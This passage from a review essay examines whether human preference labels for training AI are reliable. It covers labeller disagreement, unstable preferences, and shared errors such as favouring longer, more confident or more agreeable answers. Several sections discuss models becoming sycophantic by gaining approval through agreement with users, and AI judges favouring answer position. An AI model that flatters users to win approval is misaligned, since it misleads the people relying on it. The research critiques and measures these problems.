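| Which argument is more persuasive | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% |

The projects used different people and materials, so small differences between their agreement rates mean little. The comparison within *Safe RLHF* is more informative. Two people may agree that one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, but disagree about which matters more. If they give only an overall preference, their labels show that they chose differently but not that they agreed about helpfulness and safety.

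Agreement on persuasiveness is close to chance, although everyone included had passed two attention checks. This may be because different arguments persuade different people, but random choices would produce a similar figure.

On political and moral questions, labellers also disagree about whether the model should answer at all. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said that there were none, and the other described some. Two labellers may understand both answers and still choose differently because they disagree about the treatment of animals or about what an AI should discuss.

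### Why labellers disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They selected pairs on which labellers had preferred different answers, leaving out those where everyone's preference was slight. The selected pairs made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, of which a pair could have several. The table shows the most common ones.

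| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Different lengths or amounts of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Different formats | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| An error in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labellers' mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the labellers. None of their categories covers a labeller who did not read the answers, so if one labeller read both answers and another clicked at random, the researchers could still attribute the disagreement to a difference in length. It would help to know how often answers differed in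 length when labellers agreed. If they differed just as often, length would explain little of the disagreement.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, divides the causes into features of the material, the design of the task and the annotators themselves, and notes that these interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may interpret an ambiguous request in consistently different ways. A developer could resolve some of these disagreements by rewriting the request, but that wouldn't resolve a disagreement about which of two poems is more beautiful.

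### Crowdworkers and English teachers

If disagreement came mainly from a lack of skill, experts should agree more than crowdworkers. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared MTurk workers with three English teachers. Both groups used five-point scales to rate 200 story extracts written by people and 200 written by GPT-2, an early language model. The MTurk workers came from English-speaking countries, and each had an approval rate above 90 per cent and at least 1,000 approved tasks.

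The teachers rated the human stories one week and the GPT-2 stories the next. Each group of workers rated only one kind of story, except one that saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side. Karpinska and colleagues repeated the workers' ratings of human stories on three days with new people, so the table gives a range for those ratings.

| Raters | Coherence: human / GPT-2 | Relevance to the prompt: human / GPT-2 |
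|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 |
| Workers, side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

Workers who saw only one kind of story barely distinguished the human writing from GPT-2's. The teachers clearly distinguished them, but they had an advantage because the same three people rated both kinds and could adjust their standards. Workers did much better when they could compare the stories directly, which is encouraging for preference labels, but they still saw a smaller difference than the teachers did. Some workers probably didn't read carefully, since on average about 42 per cent of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human stories.

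Yet the teachers did not often agree with each other. Karpinska and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters. For the coherence of human stories, alpha was 0.14 among the teachers and between −0.03 and 0.14 among the workers. The teachers agreed much more about the relevance of GPT-2's stories (0.54, compared with 0.10 among the workers), many of which quickly strayed from the prompt. Neither group agreed about how enjoyable the stories were.

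The teachers' averages could therefore be informative even where their individual scores conflicted. Two of the teachers later reread and rescored the stories behind 60 of their biggest disagreements, none of them about enjoyment, and then discussed them. In about 20 per cent of cases, one teacher changed a score because the earlier one had been a lapse. Some other disputes came from missing background knowledge, or from different views on whether slang was ungrammatical. After discussion, they agreed on about 80 per cent of the stories. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95 per cent of the time on summaries they had discussed. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead one person to give way to another, and these figures do not show how often each happened.

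HelpSteer3-Preference reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for science and 0.90 for both programming and general questions. Filtering had pushed all three figures close to the maximum, so they cannot show whether specialists agree more than other labellers.

### Psychiatrists rating answers about mental health

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested expert agreement in a field where mistakes can be dangerous. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and collected 360 answers from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The psychiatrists were given written descriptions of each score, and had practised and discussed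 the scale in a 90-minute session.

| Quality | ICC for one psychiatrist |
|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.30 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.26 |
| Correctness | 0.20 |
| Empathy | 0.20 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.16 |
| Clear boundaries about what an AI can do | 0.09 |

Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.53, which is only fair.

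Disagreement was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. Scores for these answers differed from the psychiatrists' average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference in disagreement between answers about suicide and those about ADHD was statistically significant but modest.

The psychiatrists also disagreed in consistent ways. On boundaries, one gave an average score of 3.8 and another 2.1. The stricter psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and said in an interview that an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one accepted an answer if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

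Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which means that two scores for the same answer differed more, on average, than two scores picked at random from the whole set. A negative alpha can result from one rater being consistently stricter, and the ICC was tiny but positive, so the negative alpha does not mean that one psychiatrist liked the answers another disliked.

Jafari and colleagues argue that more training would not resolve such disagreements, because the psychiatrists had different but defensible ideas of good care. One put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. A rule on whether the AI must identify itself as an AI would probably have brought the scores for boundaries closer together, much as detailed rules did for photographs of building entrances, but it would not have settled which idea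 of good care was right.

The study shows that experts can disagree widely, but not that they disagree more than crowdworkers, since no crowdworkers took part. It included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so some of the disagreement could come from psychiatrists who would have scored the same answer differently a second time.

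The low ICCs also overstate the problem for preference labels, which depend less on how strict each rater is. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) gives an example from judgements of aesthetic quality. When annotators scored items one at a time, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.71 to 0.87. When they compared pairs, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.92. Comparisons would not remove every dispute between the psychiatrists, though. They might well choose differently between a warm answer with no disclaimer and a colder one with a clear disclaimer.

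### Errors, values and shared mistakes

Some researchers think developers are too quick to treat disagreement as error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that several answers may be acceptable, and that pooling everyone's choices into one score hides this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each annotator's labels instead of an average, and choosing annotators who reflect the people who will use the model. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a collection of safety ratings for AI conversations. In it, raters' demographic backgrounds helped predict their disagreements, which would not happen if they had clicked at random.

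But the teachers' lapses and the workers' hurried ratings show that some disagreement is error. Some may also come from people whose own answers are unstable, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 AI answers, and alpha between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32. Where the workers' scores differed from an AI judge's, the researchers tended to side with the AI, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. But the researchers had also designed the AI judge's instructions, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence that the workers were wrong.

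High agreement does not guarantee accuracy either, because labellers can make the same mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, though they could have checked the links by clicking.

Agreement between AI judges may also come partly from a shared bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time, but with people only about 70 per cent. All three favoured whichever answer came second, even though the order was random, and people showed no such preference. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 80 per cent for people, so a developer who selected labellers by agreement alone would have chosen the AI.

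## Whether labellers give the same answer twice

Researchers have to show the same person the same item more than once to separate settled preferences from unstable ones. Political scientists and psychologists did this with opinions and gambles long before anyone collected preference labels, and found two reasons why people answer inconsistently.

### Non-attitudes

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The idea comes from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a starting point. Converse analysed interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

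Voters' answers from four years earlier predicted their final answers about as well as those from two years earlier. If voters had simply changed their minds, the more recent answers should have been closer to the final ones. Converse concluded that some people had a fixed view and most of the others answered more or less at random. If 30 per cent have a fixed view and the rest toss a coin, 65 per cent will take the same side twice.

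The same pattern could arise if everyone had a stable opinion but the questions were too vague to measure it accurately. Converse therefore looked at people who had raised a subject unprompted. Their answers on that subject were considerably more stable, which suggests that the questions worked for people who cared about the subject.

### Constructed preferences

People can also form a preference while they are answering, from whatever the question makes them notice. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated it by asking about the same bets in two ways. In one experiment, 14 students considered six pairs of bets, including this one:

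- **Bet A:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise a loss of 150.
- **Bet B:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise a loss of 100.

On average, the two bets pay almost the same (385 and 386 points). The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They made every decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third time. They then played the bets for real money.

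Someone with a single underlying preference should ask a higher price for the bet they chose. But in 32 per cent of cases, students chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite mismatch occurred in only 5 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random mistakes could not explain this pattern. They suggested that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and reduce it too little to allow for the odds.

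Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who chose Bet B over Bet A all three times, but priced Bet A higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for Bet B. Repeating only one of the two questions would have made the student's preference look consistent.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic describes a similar conflict over road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the one that saved more lives. Slovic attributes this to people giving more weight to the most important feature when they choose than when they fill in a missing value.

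These experiments suggest that labellers could rank answers differently when scoring them one at a time than when choosing between two, even if they were consistent within each method. According to Slovic, economists eliminated reversals between bets only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Labellers repeat their task many times but usually get little feedback.

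### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that non-attitudes and constructed preferences are common in the data used to train AI. Developers rarely ask anyone to rate the same output twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for near-repeats. In PRISM, users sent messages to models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Both projects recruited raters through Prolific.

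Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
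| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

They then narrowed PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. In one case, a user wrote "Hello", and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs by likely cause:

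| Likely cause | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache (a box hidden for a treasure hunt) | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the answer | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that a person who leads an insurrection is not good | 63, 85 |

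PluriHarms has no identical repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of its requests to differ only in wording. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

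### How much of this is inconsistency?

The extreme cases are hard to explain as considered judgements, but they are less common than the headline figures suggest. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs of similar prompts had identical answers, so in the other 71 the rater may have rightly given a worse answer a lower score.

The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of pairs, although only 20 per cent of all pairs were inconsistent. This can happen if a few consistent people supply most of the pairs. Suppose one person contributes 80 pairs, eight of them inconsistent, and ten others each contribute two pairs, one consistent and one inconsistent. Overall, 18 per cent of pairs are inconsistent, but the median rater's rate is 50 per cent.

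However, the two PRISM figures probably come from different sets of pairs. An appendix reports 43,933 PRISM pairs above the same similarity threshold, and 55 per cent of them are inconsistent, close to the median rater's 56 per cent. PRISM users saw several answers to the same message, so this larger set probably includes many pairs of different answers to one prompt. Different scores for those answers would show that the user preferred one of them, which is what PRISM was meant to record.

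The finding that 57 per cent of the identical repeats were non-attitudes cannot show how common non-attitudes are among preference labels. The figure represents 25 of 44 pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues had selected because their scores differed. It would still be 57 per cent if the same people had scored thousands of other repeats consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the cases themselves. They usually called a case a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference about that kind of content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in this category, largely because of this method. They also matched only the prompt, the answer and the model, so the earlier conversation could have differed. A suggestion to change the subject may deserve a high score in one conversation and a low one in another.

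The PluriHarms total of 240 has a more serious problem. It covers seven pairs of requests, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was more harmful than the other. For example, they expected raters to object more to a request for pupils' personal details than to a question about how a school records grades. Their detailed results imply that in about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the request the researchers also considered more harmful, which is evidence of good judgement.

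The three equivalent pairs are a better test, and 29 per cent of ratings there differed by more than 15 points. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. In a pair about self-injury, the researcher treated a stated wish to avoid the risks as a real difference. Yet the researcher treated two requests about finding weaknesses in an app as equivalent, although one included the words "without exploiting them" and the other asked for detailed steps.

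### The harm verdicts that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts. Here they defined inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores.

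This ratio does not involve repeated ratings. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests at many levels of harm, yet someone who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others dangerous would have a high ratio and count as inconsistent. Someone who gives nearly every privacy request the same high score would count as consistent, which may partly explain why the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency.

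To see how this affected verdicts, they simulated votes by five raters, with a score of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11 per cent) when they drew voters only from the more consistent half, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure may come from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent.

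Li and colleagues had also chosen prompts to include many borderline cases. About 64 per cent of their target distribution was in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in scores can reverse a majority. The share of changed verdicts would probably be lower in a dataset with more clear-cut requests. It would help to know how many verdicts change when researchers remove half the raters at random.

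### Repeating the same choice

A labeller's scores can shift without changing which answer they prefer, so a better test of preference labels is to ask labellers to choose between the same answers again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten people from Prolific compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. Even when they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again only 74 per cent of the time.

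This is the most direct evidence here that single preference labels can be unstable, but the sample is very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 57 to 79 per cent. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a preference to a tie. How much personal information an answer should use is largely a matter of taste, so judgements about accuracy may be more stable.

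The result still matters for interpreting disagreement between labellers. If two labellers have identical tastes but each repeats a choice only 68 per cent of the time, they will agree with each other only about 68 per cent of the time. Agreement between labellers in the early OpenAI projects was only slightly higher, at 72 to 77 per cent. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a developer cannot assume that disagreement at this level reflects different values.

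People were much steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, and every new rating was within one point of the original. Random ratings would be that close only about half the time. But different people agreed only modestly about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37). These raters seem to have had stable but different standards, although judging similarity differs from choosing a favourite.

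### Changing the wording or the order

Labellers' answers may also depend on how their instructions are worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten freelancers scored answers under several paraphrases of the same instructions, producing 650 annotated items. The study reports a kappa of 0.80 for their consistency across the paraphrases. It also cites earlier research in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72. Both results suggest a modest effect, but the freelancers had high success rates on earlier jobs, so they may have been more careful than typical crowdworkers.

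Researchers can test for order effects by showing the same two answers again with their positions swapped. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains how to interpret the results, using AI judges. Suppose a judge has a stable favourite and picks it with probability p each time, regardless of position. The chance of getting a different winner after the swap is then

2p(1 − p),

which can never exceed 50 per cent. The AI judges chose a different winner in 55.4 per cent of swapped pairs, so random inconsistency could not fully explain their behaviour. Some of them must have been favouring a position.

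The evidence for people is less direct. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* found no overall order preference among its human labellers, which makes a strong average bias unlikely. Individual labellers could still be influenced by position, because the overall result would be the same if half always chose the first answer and half always chose the second. To rule this out, researchers would have to show the same labeller both orders.

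### Inattention, weak preferences and averaging

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently. Their PluriHarms results give this some support. On two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 24 per cent on the equivalent pair about reactors and 22 per cent on the pair about app security.

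Someone who picks scores at random produces a gap that large about half the time. If a tenth of raters did this, they would account for all of the 5 per cent, but for only about five points of each of the 24 and 22 per cent. Random clicking therefore can't explain most of the large gaps, but hasty reading might, because recognising a harmless question takes less attention than judging a technical one.

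Inattention is harder to rule out in PRISM. One person gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which a person might give without judging the reply.

Another objection is that people can have a real preference without expressing it every time. Economists use random-utility models, which treat each choice as a steady preference plus a random element, and the Bradley–Terry model can be read the same way. If someone chooses answer A in 75 per cent of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and developers can reasonably train on it. The result from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits this account. Leaving ties aside, people who chose their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time would repeat their first choice in 68 per cent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²).

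Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences, but reply that a random-utility model cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a choice that depends on wording or order. Mistaking no preference for a weak one may do limited harm. Suppose 30 per cent of labellers have an opinion and favour answer A by 80 to 20, while the rest choose at random. A still wins, but by 59 to 41, so the preference only looks weaker than it is. The harm would be greater if people with no opinion shared a habit, as careless labellers may.

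Averaging across a large dataset can cancel out some inconsistencies, but may not remove them all. In the app security pair, 22 per cent of raters gave the two requests very different scores, but the averages were 48 and 49 because some people found the first request more harmful and others the second. In the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. If those two requests are equivalent, the 15-point difference comes from their wording, and more raters would not remove it.

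Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how common such effects are in the data that companies use, or how much the effects change the resulting models. Repeating items would help show how common the effects are, but only if developers also varied the wording and the type of question.

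## Errors that labellers share

If most labellers choose the longer or more confident of two answers without checking either, repeating the question or taking a majority vote will not reveal when they are wrong.

The laboratory experiments are little help here because most tested whether crowdworkers behave like other people, not whether they are right. For example, when the Many Labs teams asked about the height of Mount Everest, they measured how far an anchor moved people's estimates, not how accurate the estimates were. A crowdworker who trusts a confident tone may be behaving as an undergraduate in a laboratory would. To find errors of this kind, researchers need an independent standard for a good answer.

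### Longer answers

Length is easy to see and often goes with thoroughness, so a hurried labeller can use it as a stand-in for quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers gave longer answers higher scores, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several later studies in which labellers tended to choose the longer answer. But the tendency can be small. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones.

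These averages don't show whether labellers liked the length itself or the extra content. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. An AI model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make the analysis excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9 per cent of the time, but that answer was also longer in 99.3 per cent of pairs.

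Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons. The weaker answer had originally been shorter than the excellent one. The researchers replaced it with a version that was longer than the excellent one by about the same number of words, and left the excellent answer unchanged. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, for example, the new version had about 1,300. The share of choices that went to the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

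Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference went with length. If quality adds Q percentage points to the excellent answer's share and length adds or subtracts L, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

This gives Q = 7.0 and L = 13.3, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent answer's original advantage. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one 57 per cent of the time. With 12 lawyers these estimates are imprecise, and the share due to length could plausibly be from 43 to 94 per cent.

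Some of this may not be a mistake, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the new versions may have been better in other ways than the ones they replaced. But in the main study the lawyers spent a median of under two minutes on each comparison, which is little time for documents that typically differed by about 600 words, even though each document appeared in two comparisons. The result also suggests that hiring experts does not remove the influence of length.

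### Confident answers

People often treat certainty as a sign of knowledge. To test whether this affects fact-checking, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers from Prolific looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

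| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the differences between their three figures are uncertain, and they could also have misjudged some answers. But the gap between the crowdworkers' and the researchers' figures was 22 percentage points for confident answers and only five for cautious ones, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

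In an earlier experiment with workers from the same platform, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Workers gave these answers lower ratings more than 97 per cent of the time, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the errors. They also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, although the facts had not changed. A poor overall impression seems to have influenced judgements that should have been separate.

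The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. They therefore typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and many probably did not look anything up.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had Prolific workers check facts with the help of an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict along with its reasoning or a confidence score, workers did worse than unaided workers on the sentences the assistant had got wrong.

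### Answers that agree with the user

A labeller who does not know the truth has little reason to prefer a correction to a pleasant answer that confirms what the user already thinks. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it gains approval with such answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had an AI model describe each pair of answers in terms of 23 features, then calculated how well each feature predicted the labeller's choice.

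Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer labellers preferred, but it was a weak one, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made labellers more likely to prefer an answer.

Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare two answers to a user who believed one of 266 misconceptions. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed convincingly. The workers, who could not use the internet, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each agreeing answer and used a reward model to pick the most appealing one. But the workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and a user who did might have been harder to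 persuade.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both how strongly each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The study covered three public datasets. The choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF came from crowdworkers, those in Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and those in Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. In tests, the grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92 per cent of the time.

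| Chosen answer, compared with the rejected one | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured the agreeable answer by 14.5 percentage points when users made valid factual claims, but by only 3.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships.

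Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, with leads of 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones. Its voters were users choosing for themselves, not paid labellers, so user feedback may reward misplaced agreement more than crowdworkers' labels do. However, some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, and the models' answers also differ in many ways besides agreeableness. The newer results weaken the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter, and suggest a narrower problem that depends on who is judging and what the user has claimed.

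### Fluent text

Good grammar used to be a useful sign that a person had written a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 MTurk workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether each one was written by a person or a machine. They were right 57.9 per cent of the time when the machine was GPT-2, and 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when it was its successor, GPT-3. They judged about 64 per cent of GPT-3's texts to be human-written, yet described about half their answers as definite.

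The workers' explanations for their guesses are more relevant to labelling than the guesses themselves, because a worker who mistakes a machine's text for a person's has not necessarily overrated it. The text may be good. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47 per cent of the comments concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only 25 per cent concerned content, although even in 2021 a model's mistakes were more likely to be in its facts than in its grammar. Clark and colleagues tried three short kinds of training, and the best raised workers' accuracy in telling machine text from human text to only 55 per cent.

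Warm language may mislead people in a similar way. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers' and experts' ratings of supportive conversations, including how well replies conveyed understanding of the other person's feelings. Crowdworkers saw strong examples of this in 50 per cent of the conversations and experts in 20 per cent.

### What checking costs

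Labellers can see length, confidence, agreement and fluency at a glance, while checking a claim takes time and knowledge. If they rely on these cues because checking is hard, making it easier should make them more accurate. Several experiments have tested this.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people on Prolific to judge difficult claims, half of them true. Each person judged 20 claims with one of several kinds of help.

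| Help | Correct | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 73% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 35% | 1.01 |

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by about the same amount, and the explanation saved a minute and a half per claim. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than if they had guessed. Many said they found the explanation convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic. A labeller who reads a well-argued answer without any sources is in much the same position.

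Labellers still share errors when they are able to search. Jain and colleagues had 475 people on Prolific research 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Individual ratings were correct 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was correct 80.6 per cent of the time. If each person had been equally likely to make a mistake on any sentence, independently of the others, a majority of five would have been correct about 90 per cent of the time. Many of the mistakes must therefore have fallen on the same sentences.

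Showing people the AI assistant's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised their accuracy from about 69 to 73 per cent on the 280 sentences that were hardest for the assistant. Practice may have helped more, since unaided individual accuracy on the full set reached 82.7 per cent in a later round with the same pool of workers. However, people rated about 13 sentences an hour in the later experiments, compared with 25 in the first, so taking more time may explain part of the improvement.

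*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) provides some direct evidence that time matters. MTurk workers had either 60 or 90 seconds to judge answers to questions about a text, and they were more accurate with 90.

People with expertise can still miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers checked chatbots' answers to medical questions. At least two people read each of 1,741 passages that made a factual claim. They were unanimous on 77 per cent of the passages, and they judged all but six of these to be free of errors.

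An AI model then looked for errors that the annotators had missed. Medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed 834 passages, most of which had either divided the annotators or been flagged only by the AI. Cecil and Freedman compared the original annotators' verdicts on these passages with the medical experts' verdicts. About 70 per cent of the time, the expert had found an error that the annotator had missed. The reverse happened less than 3 per cent of the time.

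The 70 per cent applies only to passages already under suspicion, not to chatbot answers in general. The reviewers also disagreed with one another, two medical experts on 19 per cent of the passages they both saw and two fact-checkers on 33 per cent. Still, the original annotators' near-unanimity was clearly poor evidence that the passages were correct.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI annotators with tools for checking answers identified the more accurate of two long factual answers more often than human annotators did. It suggests that time limits and fatigue may have made the human annotators less accurate. When labellers can't check the answers they rate, training an AI on their ratings can make people more likely to approve of its wrong answers.

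### Shared errors and shared tastes

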